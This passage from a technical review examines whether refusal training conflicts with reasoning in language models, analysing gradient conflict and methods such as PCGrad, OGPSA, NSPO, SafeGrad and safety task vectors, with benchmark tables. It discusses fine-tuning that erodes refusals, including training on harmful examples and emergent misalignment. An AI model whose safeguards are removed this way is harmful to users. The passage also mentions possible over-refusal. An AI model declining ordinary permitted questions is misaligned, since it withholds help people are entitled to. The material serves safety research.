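| (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | 0.6 | 1 | −0.06 |
| (−0.8, 0.6) | (1, 0) | 0 | −1 | 0 |

In the first three rows, refusal and reasoning share activations to the same degree, but the effect on reasoning ranges from harm to benefit. In the last row, the errors are directly opposed, but reasoning is unaffected because the activations don't overlap. Shared activations are therefore necessary for conflict in a layer but not sufficient. The overlaps researchers have found between refusal and reasoning activations are evidence only about the first factor.

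For examples with many tokens, the inner product for a layer is the sum of this expression over every pair of tokens, one from each example, so conflict at some pairs can cancel agreement at others. Some training methods act only on the first factor. For example, the method in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025) removes the part of each safety gradient that would act on activations from general tasks.

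The formula also suggests how the fixed-thought refusals of Huang and colleagues could cause conflict without affecting mathematical skill. After the first sentence of a thought, those refusals train the model to stop thinking, while worked solutions train it to continue, so the error signals for the end-of-thinking marker would point in opposite directions. If the activations at that point are similar for harmful requests and mathematics problems, the gradients conflict. Because this conflict is over when to stop thinking, it would change an output habit. Measuring the inner product token by token could test this.

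### How often safety and task gradients oppose each other

Published measurements mostly compare safety with tasks that require little reasoning. Sun and colleagues leave the diagnosis of gradient conflict to future work.

Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, studied what happens when customers fine-tune a safety-trained model on their own data. They compared the gradient on the customers' data with the gradient of a safety loss, and varied the share of harmful examples in that data. By default they used Gemma 3 4B and SST2, a dataset of sentences labeled by sentiment.

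| Harmful share of the data | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.02 | −0.05 | −0.09 | −0.13 | −0.16 |

The harmless data did not conflict with safety. For entirely harmful data, the cosine similarity was only −0.16, even though training a model to answer harmful requests is about as opposed to refusal training as any task could be. That figure is a useful reference point for judging other results.

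*NeuronGuard* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) also used SST2, with a Llama model, and tracked the cosine through training. It reports conflict in "a large fraction of fine-tuning steps". This need not contradict the figure of 0.02, because the cosine can average near zero and still be negative at many steps. Some of the conflict may also have come from the safety loss, which was more demanding than ordinary refusal training because it required the model to refuse even with its most safety-relevant neurons switched off.

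The inner product of two unrelated gradients is negative about half the time by chance, so a rate of conflict should be compared with that baseline. *CORD* (2026), a paper from outside safety research, records 2,741 pairs of gradients from an agent learning a simulated shopping task. One gradient in each pair came from reinforcement learning and the other from distillation, which trains the agent to imitate another model. The two conflicted in 48.2% of pairs, even though both were meant to improve the agent at the same task. Frequent conflict therefore suggests real opposition only if it occurs in well over half of steps, or if the negative inner products are larger in magnitude than the positive ones.

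The training method can also shift the baseline. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026) analyzes gradients that share a component, μ, across tasks. Suppose two answers contribute μ + u and μ + v to the gradient. Supervised fine-tuning averages them, which keeps μ, so even unrelated tasks have gradients with a positive cosine. GRPO weights each answer by how its score compares with the rest of its group, and the weights sum to zero. With weights of 1 and −1, μ cancels, leaving u − v. The analysis assumes that gradients decompose this way. If they do, a safety gradient from supervised fine-tuning could look more compatible with reasoning than one from reinforcement learning simply because it retains μ.

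### Why a cosine near zero proves little

Unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular in a model's activation space, and far closer to perpendicular in its weight space, which has many more dimensions. The cosine between two random vectors in d dimensions is typically about 1/√d, or roughly 0.00001 for seven billion weights. A measured cosine between safety and reasoning gradients can therefore look negligible and still be far larger than chance would produce.

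Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, while studying which harmless training examples make a model less safe. They suspected that some examples push a model back towards its state before alignment, the training that makes it follow instructions and behave safely. To test this, they subtracted the aligned weights from the pretrained weights to get a "reversion direction", r, and compared it with the gradients of 500 examples from Dolly, an instruction-following dataset. Over all the weights, the cosines were about 0.006, even where they found significant correlations.

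They therefore introduced a measure called TopK-Cosine, which uses only the weights that alignment changed most:

TopK-Cosine = (g_K · r_K) / (‖g_K‖·‖r_K‖)

K is the set of the 1,000 weights that changed most in a chosen part of the model, and g_K and r_K are the gradient and reversion direction restricted to those weights. The table compares the fifth of examples with the largest gradients with the middle fifth. The correlation is between gradient length and TopK-Cosine.

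| Model and weights | Largest gradients | Middle gradients | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, last layer, attention values | 0.119 | 0.104 | 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5, last layer, attention output | 0.276 | 0.244 | 0.39 |
| Qwen2.5, middle layers | −0.004 | −0.004 | 0.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, last layer, neuron block | 0.104 | 0.102 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, middle layers | −0.020 | −0.024 | 0.03 |

The relationship appears in the last layer but not in the middle ones. TopK-Cosine gives larger values than ordinary cosine, but they are not necessarily more informative. For the attention values in Qwen's last layer, the ordinary cosines were only 0.029 and 0.027, but their correlation with gradient length was 0.50, higher than for TopK-Cosine. Restricting the comparison to one layer was therefore enough to reveal the pattern without TopK-Cosine. TopK-Cosine can also miss a conflict among weights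 that alignment changed only slightly.

The sign of these results is harder to explain. If the gradient points along the reversion direction, a training step moves the model away from its pretrained state, but Bach and colleagues interpret positive values as movement towards it. Unless they reversed a sign without stating it, the gradient results are evidence against their hypothesis. They do have separate evidence for the hypothesis, since training on the examples with the largest gradients left both models' output probabilities closer to the pretrained model's than training on the middle ones did.

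The reversion direction covers everything that alignment changed, including instruction-following, and the Dolly examples are mostly ordinary instructions, so the experiment doesn't measure conflict between refusal and reasoning. It is more useful as a caution about interpreting a small cosine.

Noise also makes real conflicts look smaller, because researchers estimate gradients from small batches and each estimate includes random variation. If the noise in each gradient has nine times the squared length of the true gradient, a true cosine of −0.5 will show up as about −0.05. Damage from the conflict can still accumulate over many steps as the noise averages out.

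The cosine also doesn't measure the gradients' lengths, which affect how much damage a step does. In a sample of 10,000 Dolly examples, Bach and colleagues found an average length of 16.8 in the group with the largest gradients and 3.9 in the middle group. At the same cosine and step size, the first group would change another loss about four times as much. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on the first group raised its rate of harmful answers from 2.1% to 18.4%, while fine-tuning on the middle group raised it to 5.8%. Most of the examples with the largest gradients called for very short answers, which a chat model rarely gives, so they conflicted with the model's usual style more than with its values.

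Comparisons within a single skill can help show what counts as a small cosine. *Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't* (2026) compares correct solutions to the same math problems. On six problems, the average cosine was 0.45 between solutions that used the same method and 0.13 between solutions that used different methods. If two correct solutions to one problem can have a cosine this low, a cosine near zero between a refusal and a solution is weak evidence that they use separate internal representations.

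Some studies also subtract an average before comparing gradients. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) does this for 800 coding examples, half of them chosen to make a model misaligned, using gradients from one attention layer with more than 26 million values. Subtracting the average makes groups of similar examples easier to see, but it changes what the sign of the cosine means. If the average cosine is 0.4, a pair's cosine of 0.3 becomes −0.1, even though a step on either example would still help with the other.

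### Training on the examples with the least conflict

If gradient conflict makes a model lose an ability, training on examples with little conflict should preserve it. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this for refusal in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. They studied safety lost during later training, the reverse of the safety tax, but their experiment is a more direct test of whether conflict causes the loss than measuring cosines is.

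The researchers started with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and two copies with extra refusal training, one on 256 examples and the other on about 10,000. Harmful requests succeeded 6.2% of the time against the original model and never against the copies. The researchers then fine-tuned all the weights of each model on 100 examples from Alpaca, a dataset of harmless instructions. They chose the examples either at random or by taking those that one of two published methods ranked lowest in conflict. The first method compares each example's gradient with the gradient from a set of harmful examples and treats low similarity as low conflict. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded after fine-tuning.

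| Starting model | Random examples | Least conflict, first method | Least conflict, second method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.2 | 52.7 | 66.7 |
| Extra refusal training, 256 examples | 83.0 | 54.2 | 61.8 |
| Extra refusal training, 10,000 examples | 63.4 | 54.6 | 70.6 |

Choosing examples with less conflict reduced the damage by 9 to 29 points in five of the six comparisons and increased it in the sixth. Even in the best case, more than half of the harmful requests succeeded. Guo and colleagues conclude that conflict affects how severe the damage is, but that general drift, the movement of the weights during any fine-tuning, is enough to cause it.

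The conclusion is reasonable for conflict as they measured it, but the examples with the least conflict may still have had some. The first method also uses harmful answers to represent the opposite of refusal, and an example could differ from those answers and still oppose the refusal loss. The ranking came before fine-tuning, so it could not account for conflict that developed later.

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) describes how such a delayed conflict could arise. Under its assumptions, fine-tuning on harmless data curves into safety-sensitive directions. The distance moved along those directions grows with the square of training time, and the harm grows with the square of that distance. Doubling the training time would therefore multiply the harm by 16, as long as the approximation holds. The harm could be tiny at first and severe later, even if the initial gradients showed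 no conflict.

Guo and colleagues found a change that could make refusal especially sensitive to drift. They estimated how strongly small weight changes affect the model's outputs in the most sensitive direction, which they call sharpness. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, sharpness for refusals had risen 11.2-fold in part of the last layer's neuron block, compared with 1.2-fold in a similar experiment on a model trained to answer science questions. Copying the last layer's activations from the safe model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of the difference in how strongly the models favored refusing. This is weaker evidence for the last layer's importance than it seems, because those activations almost completely determine the next token, whichever layer caused the change.

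The loss of safety was easy to reverse, as it was when Zheng and colleagues retrained a model on ten refusals. Training on ten safety examples brought the rate of successful harmful requests back to zero. For the copy with 10,000 extra refusal examples, starting each answer with an apology cut the rate from 59.6% to 2.1%.

The conclusion about drift doesn't directly apply to the safety tax. First-order conflict is symmetric because the inner product of two gradients is the same whichever loss the model trains on, but the effects of curvature can differ because each loss has its own curvature. Refusal could therefore be fragile under drift while reasoning is robust, and the difference in sharpness between refusals and science questions suggests a similar asymmetry.

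Still, fine-tuning the original Llama model on 100 Alpaca examples lowered its MMLU score from 68.6% to 55.0%, while the extra refusal training on 10,000 examples, at a lower learning rate, lowered it only to 63.1%. MMLU mainly tests knowledge rather than reasoning, but the comparison shows that a model can lose many points after training that contains no refusals. Researchers studying the safety tax could check for this by training a second copy of the model on the same amount of harmless data with the same settings. They would then attribute to refusal only the additional loss after refusal training.

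## Training with the conflicting part of the gradient removed

Comparing gradients can show that part of a refusal update works against reasoning, but not whether the model needs that part to learn to refuse. Researchers can test this by removing the conflicting part and training on what remains. If the model still learns to refuse, that part was unnecessary, and any loss of reasoning ability it caused was avoidable interference. If the model no longer learns to refuse, the two goals may really compete, at least near the weights where training started.

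### The projection step

These experiments build on PCGrad, short for "projecting conflicting gradients". Yu, Kumar and colleagues introduced it in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020) for networks that learn several tasks at once. When the refusal gradient g_s and the reasoning gradient g_r have a negative inner product, the method replaces g_s with

g_s′ = g_s − (⟨g_s, g_r⟩ / ‖g_r‖²)·g_r

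When the inner product is zero or positive, g_s stays as it is. Suppose g_s is (1, 3) and g_r is (1, −2). Their inner product is −5 and the squared length of g_r is 5, so the formula adds g_r to g_s and gives (2, 1). This gradient is perpendicular to g_r, so a small step along it leaves the reasoning loss unchanged. The step still lowers the refusal loss, but half as fast as a step along the original g_s.

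Removing the conflicting part leaves 1 − c² of the gradient's squared length, where c is the cosine between the two gradients. Here c is about −0.71, so about half remains. If c is −1, nothing remains and the model can't learn from that step. Yu and colleagues prove that with two convex losses and small enough steps, PCGrad either reaches the lowest combined loss or stops where the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, which is how unavoidable competition would look.

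Yu and colleagues argue that conflicting gradients do damage when one is also much longer than the other and the loss curves sharply. A step then improves the dominant task less, and harms the other task more, than expected from the gradients. Conflict alone isn't harmful in their view, because averaging the two gradients is a correct way to lower the combined loss. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) criticizes PCGrad for having no clear objective at each step. It also notes that PCGrad works well only if it handles the tasks in random order, which suggests that removing the conflicting part may not always be right.

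Removing a conflict from the gradient doesn't always remove it from the training step. Yu and colleagues pass the projected gradient to an optimizer such as Adam, whose rescaling can bring the conflict back. In the example, Adam's first step rescales (2, 1) to (1, 1). The inner product with g_r is then −1, so the reasoning loss rises. The guarantees for the three methods below were proved assuming plain gradient steps.

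### Projecting only when the gradients conflict

Sun, Liu and colleagues use projection in the reinforcement learning stage of SAVeR². At each step, the model answers a batch of harmful prompts, and a grader's scores for the answers give a refusal gradient. The model also attempts a pool of reasoning problems, and the method measures how strongly each problem's gradient opposes the refusal gradient. It keeps the problems with the least conflict and averages their gradients. If this average still opposes the refusal gradient, the method applies the PCGrad formula to the refusal gradient and leaves the reasoning gradient unchanged.

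Keeping only the problems with the least conflict preserves more of the refusal gradient but weakens the protection. Suppose the refusal gradient has an inner product of 1 with one problem's gradient and −3 with another's. The average is −1, so the method would remove the conflicting part of the refusal gradient. If it keeps only the first problem, it finds no conflict and applies the full refusal gradient, which harms performance on the second problem.

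The researchers tested each part of the method on R1-7B. The table gives their results in percent, and higher is better in every column. BSA tests whether the model handles risky requests properly in its thoughts as well as its answers.

| R1-7B | StrongReject | BSA | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50.16 | 31.69 | 92.80 | 39.76 |
| SAVeR² without reasoning data | 98.29 | 61.92 | 90.60 | 30.13 |
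| SAVeR² without projection | 98.93 | 68.66 | 90.60 | 32.53 |
| Full SAVeR² | 99.57 | 78.01 | 93.06 | 33.73 |

Projection didn't stop the model from learning to refuse. Safety scores were slightly higher with it on StrongReject and nine points higher on BSA. On MATH500, projection recovered the two points that the model had lost without it. (A score of 93.06% is not a whole number of problems out of 500, so it may be an average over several runs or a misprint.)

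The coding results are much weaker. Of the 166 problems in this version of LiveCodeBench, the original model solved 66, the model trained without projection solved 54, and the model trained with it solved 56. The gain of two problems could easily be chance, and the full method still solved ten fewer than the original model. It did not eliminate the safety tax on this benchmark, although Sun, Liu and colleagues describe it as effectively doing so. Ordinary GRPO with a single safety reward did slightly better here, solving 58 problems (34.94%), but scored lower on most of the other benchmarks.

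The larger and smaller models had no such loss. On LiveCodeBench, the 14-billion-parameter model rose from 50.00% to 51.20% and the 1.5-billion-parameter model from 13.25% to 13.86%. Qwen3-4B-Thinking lost less than half a point on MATH500, while its safety score on a set of jailbreak prompts rose from 84% to 100%.

These models were also trained on reasoning problems during refusal training, which can raise scores with or without projection. Sun, Liu and colleagues are inconsistent about how much of this reasoning training they used. Their equations add the reasoning gradient to the projected refusal gradient at every step, but their pseudocode updates the weights with the refusal gradient alone.

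### Removing a capability subspace at every step

Sun, Zhang and colleagues use a stricter rule in orthogonal gradient projection for safety alignment (OGPSA). OGPSA always removes the part of the refusal gradient that lies in a small subspace linked to general ability, even if that part would have improved general ability.

To find the subspace, the researchers take 200 examples of helpful answers and 200 of truthful ones, and compute the average gradient for each set. They subtract from the second gradient its component along the first and scale both to length 1, which gives two perpendicular directions, u₁ and u₂. Each refusal gradient then becomes

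g_s′ = g_s − ⟨g_s, u₁⟩·u₁ − ⟨g_s, u₂⟩·u₂

To first order, a step along g_s′ leaves both average losses unchanged, and no other direction with that property lowers the refusal loss faster. Because the gradients change as the model learns, the researchers recompute u₁ and u₂ every 30 steps in supervised fine-tuning and every 5 steps in DPO.

They trained two chat models on 10,000 harmful prompts, with refusals written by GPT-4o-mini. They also tested two simpler remedies. Merging averages the weights of the original and refusal-trained models, and replay mixes 10,000 general examples into the refusal data. The table shows the results, in percent, for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after supervised fine-tuning. IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and SimpleQA consists of obscure factual questions.

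| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | StrongReject | GPQA | MMLU | IFEval | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 44.83 | 34.18 | 73.50 | 64.33 | 3.33 |
| Plain refusal training | 90.48 | 34.18 | 72.00 | 57.30 | 0.79 |
| With merging | 66.65 | 34.04 | 72.64 | 61.74 | 2.24 |
| With replay | 70.38 | 23.57 | 69.93 | 53.42 | 3.47 |
| With projection | 87.37 | 34.68 | 73.21 | 63.03 | 3.61 |

Plain refusal training did little harm to reasoning in this experiment. GPQA scores didn't change and MMLU scores fell by 1.5 points, while IFEval scores fell by seven points. Projection reversed most of the IFEval loss, so it mainly protected instruction-following. This is good evidence of avoidable interference, but there was almost no loss of reasoning to recover.

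Merging, which amounts to taking half of the refusal update, kept 48% of the safety gain on StrongReject and 37% of the loss on IFEval. Projection kept 93% of the gain and only 18% of the loss. A smaller update in the same direction would probably have given up more of the safety gain to reduce the IFEval loss as much as projection did, so the direction of the update seems to have mattered.

Replay did surprisingly badly, lowering GPQA to about the level of guessing and reducing IFEval further than refusal training alone did. The replayed answers came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of answers from other models, so the model may have been learning to imitate worse answers than its own. ThinkSafe avoids this problem by using the model's own answers to harmless prompts. In SAVeR², where the model also generated its own answers, adding reasoning problems without projection raised the LiveCodeBench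 score by four problems, so the poor result here is evidence against this data more than against replay in general.

Projection affected reasoning less consistently with the other training methods. Plain DPO lowered Qwen's GPQA score to 31.31%, and projection brought it back to 34.51%. Projection also strengthened refusal, raising StrongReject from 63.60% to 72.64%. But with supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO, projection raised GPQA only from 30.98% to 31.31% and lowered MMLU by 1.5 points. It still improved instruction-following, raising IFEval from 51.94% to 63.96%.

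In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, protecting general ability reduced the safety gain more. Plain DPO raised StrongReject from 56.59% to 97.66% but cut IFEval from 67.28% to 41.22%. Projection kept most of the model's instruction-following, with IFEval at 63.77%, but StrongReject was 85.89%, about 12 points lower than with plain DPO. Llama's GPQA score was already below chance before training, so it can't be used to detect a loss of reasoning.

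Sun, Zhang and colleagues report that projection raised Qwen's average gain over the original model from 33.98% to 42.74% in the two-stage training, but most of this increase came from one benchmark. SimpleQA, which went from 0.53% to 3.03%, accounts for about 7.5 of the 8.8 points. The researchers average the relative changes on ten benchmarks, so a small change from a very low starting score counts heavily. They advise reading the average alongside the individual scores.

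An appendix covers mathematics more directly. After supervised fine-tuning, projection raised Qwen's GSM8K score from 89.61% to 90.83%, its AIME 2024 score from 8.82% to 9.22% and its AIME 2025 score from 6.08% to 6.47%. After DPO, two of the three scores rose by less than half a point and the third fell. The comparison leaves out the original model's scores, so it doesn't show how much refusal training had reduced mathematical ability, if at all.

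In another run, the researchers replaced both reference sets with 200 GSM8K problems. AIME 2024 rose from 8.82% to 10.98%, AIME 2025 from 6.08% to 7.65%, and StrongReject slightly, from 90.48% to 91.23%. Removing a mathematics gradient therefore didn't make refusal harder to learn. This is the OGPSA result most relevant to whether refusal training and reasoning compete, though a gain of about two points on AIME is less than one problem out of 30.

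The same run also raised the SimpleQA score from 0.79% to 3.44%, nearly as much as using truthful answers did, although grade-school mathematics has little to do with the obscure facts that SimpleQA tests. This may be because all the reference sets train the model to answer questions, while refusal training teaches it to decline them. If so, projection may have worked largely by preventing over-refusal, which none of the ten main benchmarks measures directly.

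### Keeping updates away from reasoning activations

Gradient projection has little signal to use when a model already reasons well and its reasoning gradient is close to zero. In *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, Niu, Xiao and colleagues introduce NSPO, which avoids this problem by protecting activations instead.

They start by running 1,000 examples of common-sense questions, mathematics and code through the original model. For each linear layer with weights W, they collect the layer's input vectors as the columns of a matrix K. An update Δ leaves the layer's outputs on these inputs unchanged if ΔK = 0, because then

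(W + Δ)K = WK + ΔK = WK

Such an update acts only on input directions that the recorded examples don't use. The researchers call these directions the null space. In the two-weight example, the reasoning prompt uses only the first input, so the method would change the refusal update from (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 0.8) and leave the reasoning output unchanged.

Few directions are likely to be completely unused across thousands of recorded tokens, so Niu and colleagues use the eigenvalues of KKᵀ to measure how strongly the recorded inputs use each direction. They treat a direction as free if its eigenvalue is below 0.0005, and project every refusal gradient onto the free directions during reinforcement learning.

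If the recorded inputs did not use the free directions at all, this guarantee would hold for updates of any size, not only to first order. Each layer would produce the same outputs on those inputs, so the next layer would receive the same inputs as before. The cutoff makes the guarantee approximate. It also covers only the recorded examples, and a new mathematics problem may use directions that looked free.

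The table compares NSPO with two other training methods from the same study. The first two columns of results show the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer, so lower is better. W-DOOR trains a model toward safe answers and away from harmful ones.

| Model and training | HarmBench | SORRY-Bench | GSM8K | MATH | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, original | 7.50 | 34.15 | 75.44 | 27.55 | 13.37 |
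| Llama3-8B, DPO on safety labels | 5.67 | 14.83 | 62.55 | 22.85 | 10.71 |
| Llama3-8B, NSPO | 0.18 | 16.81 | 76.42 | 27.10 | 13.43 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 13.83 | 41.88 | 81.65 | 74.80 | 24.07 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, W-DOOR | 0.51 | 15.00 | 57.85 | 37.15 | 22.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, NSPO | 0.50 | 19.54 | 81.96 | 75.05 | 24.05 |

NSPO made both models much safer with almost no change in their reasoning scores. In Qwen, it matched W-DOOR on HarmBench and scored 24 points higher on GSM8K. W-DOOR prevented a few more harmful answers on SORRY-Bench, but this advantage seems too small to require losing half the MATH score, so most of W-DOOR's damage was probably avoidable.

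These comparisons can't show that projection was responsible, because the training methods differ in other ways. Niu and colleagues also ran a closer comparison with GRPO, the algorithm NSPO modifies. Without a penalty for drifting from the original model, GRPO made the model safer but substantially lowered its general scores. With the penalty, it preserved those scores but lost much of the safety gain. NSPO, which replaces the penalty with projection, did well on both safety and general scores. The penalty's strength is unclear because the main text gives its coefficient as 0.1 and the appendix gives 0.001. A weaker penalty might have allowed larger safety gains.

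The choice of reference examples made little difference. With a projection built from code alone, Qwen scored 83.17% on GSM8K and 74.90% on MATH after training. With one built from mathematics alone, it scored 82.94% and 75.10%. The model may use mostly the same activations for code and mathematics, so that protecting one also protects the other. Alternatively, its mathematical ability may have survived for a reason unrelated to which directions the method protected, such as the small learning rate.

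### Protecting refusal while a model learns mathematics

Yi and colleagues use the PCGrad formula in the opposite direction. Their method, SafeGrad, protects a safety-trained model while it learns from a customer's data. When the gradient from that data conflicts with the gradient of a safety loss, SafeGrad removes the conflicting part of the data's gradient, then adds the safety gradient.

In one test, the customer's data consisted of GSM8K problems mixed with 5% to 25% harmful examples. Averaged over these mixtures, models trained with ordinary fine-tuning gave harmful answers 33.2% of the time and solved 60.0% of test problems. Models trained with SafeGrad gave harmful answers 3.8% of the time and solved 66.2%. SafeGrad therefore let the model learn the mathematics task without losing its refusals.

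Part of SafeGrad's benefit comes from its safety loss, which compares the model's full output probabilities with those of the original model instead of training only on the words of a refusal. In a test on sentiment data with 20% harmful examples, ordinary fine-tuning gave a harmful-answer rate of 54.1%. Projection with an ordinary refusal loss reduced it to 11.7%, and projection with SafeGrad's loss reduced it to 4.4%.

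### How much of the refusal gradient survives

Without knowing how large the deleted component was, it is hard to judge whether it mattered. Sun, Liu and colleagues derive a formula for the share of the refusal gradient that SAVeR² retains, equivalent to the 1 − c² above, but report no measured values. The share is also unreported for the OGPSA and NSPO experiments.

Yi and colleagues measured a cosine of −0.16 for entirely harmful data, which gives a rough idea of how large the conflict is likely to be for SAVeR² and OGPSA. Projection at that angle keeps about 97% of the gradient's squared length. For OGPSA to remove a tenth of the squared length, the refusal gradient would need a cosine of about 0.22 with both u₁ and u₂. If refusal and reasoning gradients are closer to perpendicular than that, these methods delete very little at each step, so it is unsurprising that the model still learns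 to refuse. The deletion could still protect reasoning, since small conflicts can add up.

NSPO could remove much more, because it blocks many directions in every layer. If it left a quarter of a layer's input directions free and the gradient were spread evenly across all the input directions, the gradient would keep a quarter of its squared length and so be half as long. A shorter update may do less damage to reasoning just because it changes the model less, although Adam's rescaling would cancel some of the shrinkage.

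Niu and colleagues prove that projection never lengthens the gradient, but they set no lower limit on how short it can become. They also prove that a small enough projected step won't make the safety objective worse, but that would be true even if the step had length zero. In their plots, NSPO shifts the weights further than GRPO does, which would suggest that projection isn't shrinking the updates. But they drew the plots with t-SNE, which displays high-dimensional data in two dimensions and doesn't reliably preserve distances.

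The guarantees also allow losses over many steps. For SAVeR², the first-order harm to the protected reasoning objective is zero or less, but the curvature term from the single-step bound remains and adds up over training. Without a value for the curvature limit L, the bound can't be used to calculate how many points could be lost. The loss of ten LiveCodeBench problems doesn't contradict the bound, and could come from curvature, noisy estimates of the reasoning gradient, or differences between the benchmark and the training problems.

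### Random directions as a control

A projection might preserve reasoning for reasons unrelated to the directions it removes. Researchers can check this by removing random directions instead. If that preserves reasoning equally well, the choice of directions doesn't explain the effect.

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, ran this control in a study of emergent misalignment, where training a model on a narrow set of bad advice can make it give harmful answers on unrelated topics. Nadaf found a few directions in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct that separate a reckless speaker from a careful one, and projected them out of the activations throughout training. The share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Projecting out a random subspace with the same number of dimensions had no effect.

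For OGPSA, removing a random subspace of equal size would be too weak a control. Random directions in weight space are almost perpendicular to any gradient, so removing two of them barely changes it. A better control would use directions that are unrelated to general ability but account for the same share of the refusal gradient. For NSPO, removing the same number of random directions would be more informative, since this would remove a substantial part of each layer's gradient.

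Sun, Zhang and colleagues ran one test that comes close to a control. They computed OGPSA's two directions at the start of supervised fine-tuning and never updated them. The model scored only 1.02% on SimpleQA and 58.04% on IFEval, barely better than with plain refusal training. When the directions were updated every 30 steps, it scored 3.61% and 63.03%. Removing just any two directions is therefore not enough. However, the outdated directions may also have removed less of the gradient, so the test doesn't fully separate the effect of which directions are removed from the effect of how much gradient is removed.

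Nadaf also applied the persona projection to the weight gradient instead of the activations. This had no effect: 26.6% of answers were misaligned with the projection and 26.7% without it. Blocking some weight changes evidently didn't stop the model from learning the same behavior through others. Similarly, a model trained with SAVeR² or OGPSA may learn to refuse using activations that reasoning also uses, even though each update avoided a conflict with the reasoning gradient. Success with these methods is evidence that a less harmful update exists, but not that refusal and reasoning have separate representations.

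Projecting reasoning directions out of the activations during refusal training would test that more directly. Researchers would need to confirm that the model still learned to refuse, because Nadaf's successful projection also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad advice it was being trained on.

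## Safety subspaces and task vectors in the weights

Gradient projection alters a refusal update at each step of training. Researchers can also take the whole weight change after training and add it to another model, subtract it, or delete part of it. If refusal and reasoning need different values for the same weights, adding a refusal update to a model that has learned mathematics should lower its mathematics score.

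### Task arithmetic

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues introduced this kind of editing in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022). They subtract a model's weights before fine-tuning from its weights afterward, which gives a task vector:

τ = θ(after) − θ(before)

Adding several task vectors to the original model can produce one model that handles all the tasks. Subtracting a vector can remove a behavior, such as toxic writing, with little effect on anything else.

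Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues study when such sums work in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023), using a property called weight disentanglement. Take a refusal vector τ_s and a reasoning vector τ_r. For every reasoning prompt x and any scaling factors α and β, the property requires

f(x; θ + α·τ_s + β·τ_r) = f(x; θ + β·τ_r)

where f is the model's output. Adding the refusal vector must leave the answers to reasoning prompts exactly as they were, and adding the reasoning vector must do the same for harmful prompts. The full definition in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) adds that prompts from neither task must get the original model's output.

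*Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, says that the success of adding task vectors depends on their lying in roughly perpendicular subspaces. The two-weight unit from the first section shows that perpendicularity is neither sufficient nor necessary for addition to work. The unit's reasoning input is (1, 0) and its harmful input is (0.6, 0.8). Suppose reasoning training should raise the reasoning output by 0.8 and refusal training should raise the harmful output by 1.

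| Refusal vector | Reasoning vector | Cosine between them | Rise in reasoning output | Rise in harmful output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | 1.4 | 1 |
| (0, 1.25) | (0.8, −0.6) | −0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |

The merge's success depends on whether each vector is perpendicular to the other task's inputs, not to the other vector. In the first row, the vectors are perpendicular to each other, but the merged unit overshoots on reasoning. In the second, they partly oppose each other, and the merge works perfectly.

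*RAIN-Merging* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in real models. The task vectors for reasoning and for following instructions are nearly perpendicular, but a merged model can still fail to write the marker that ends its thinking. Such a model may still be able to reason, even though its output format has changed.

In a real network, disentanglement also depends on nonlinear effects. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues replaced image-recognition models with linear approximations, accuracy after adding task vectors dropped significantly. A first-order calculation therefore can't fully predict whether adding task vectors will work.

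### Restoring refusals after mathematics training

Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, use a method called RESTA, which adds a safety vector to a chat model's weights to restore the safety it can lose when trained on mathematics. They made the vector by training a copy of Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful questions with compliant answers, then subtracting the copy's weights from the original's. Subtracting the base model's weights instead would have left the effects of helpfulness training in the vector too.

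They then added half of this vector to models fine-tuned on other tasks. After full fine-tuning on mathematics, 12.9% of the model's answers to harmful questions were unsafe. Adding the safety vector reduced this to 1.8%, slightly below the original chat model's 2.2%, and GSM8K accuracy went from 31.4% to 31.8%. With low-rank fine-tuning, unsafe answers fell from 31.1% to 10.5% and GSM8K accuracy stayed at 26.4%. Models fine-tuned on code solved only one or two fewer of the 164 HumanEval problems. The models therefore kept nearly all the skill they had gained from fine-tuning when their refusals were restored, though Llama-2 is a weak reasoner by current standards.

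Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, filter the new update instead of adding another one. In each layer, they subtract the base model's weights from the chat model's to get an alignment matrix V, and from it they calculate

C = V·Vᵀ / ‖V‖

Hsu and colleagues multiply the fine-tuning update by C in layers where doing so would change its direction a lot. Llama-2-7B-Chat, fine-tuned on dialogue summaries and 100 harmful examples, had a harmfulness score of 2.63 on a scale from 1 to 5. Applying C to about a tenth of the layers lowered this to 1.30, while the summary score fell only from 50.7% to 49.8%. For a model fine-tuned on harmful examples alone, they applied C to every layer, and its scores for harmfulness and general chat returned almost exactly to their original values.

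That last result doesn't show that V contains anything specific to safety, because deleting the harmful update entirely would have produced it too. C is also not an exact projection. If V stretches two perpendicular directions by 3 and 1, C multiplies them by about 2.8 and 0.3, whereas an exact projection would leave both unchanged. Safe LoRA therefore gives more weight to the directions that chat training changed most, whatever that training taught. Hsu and colleagues did not test mathematics.

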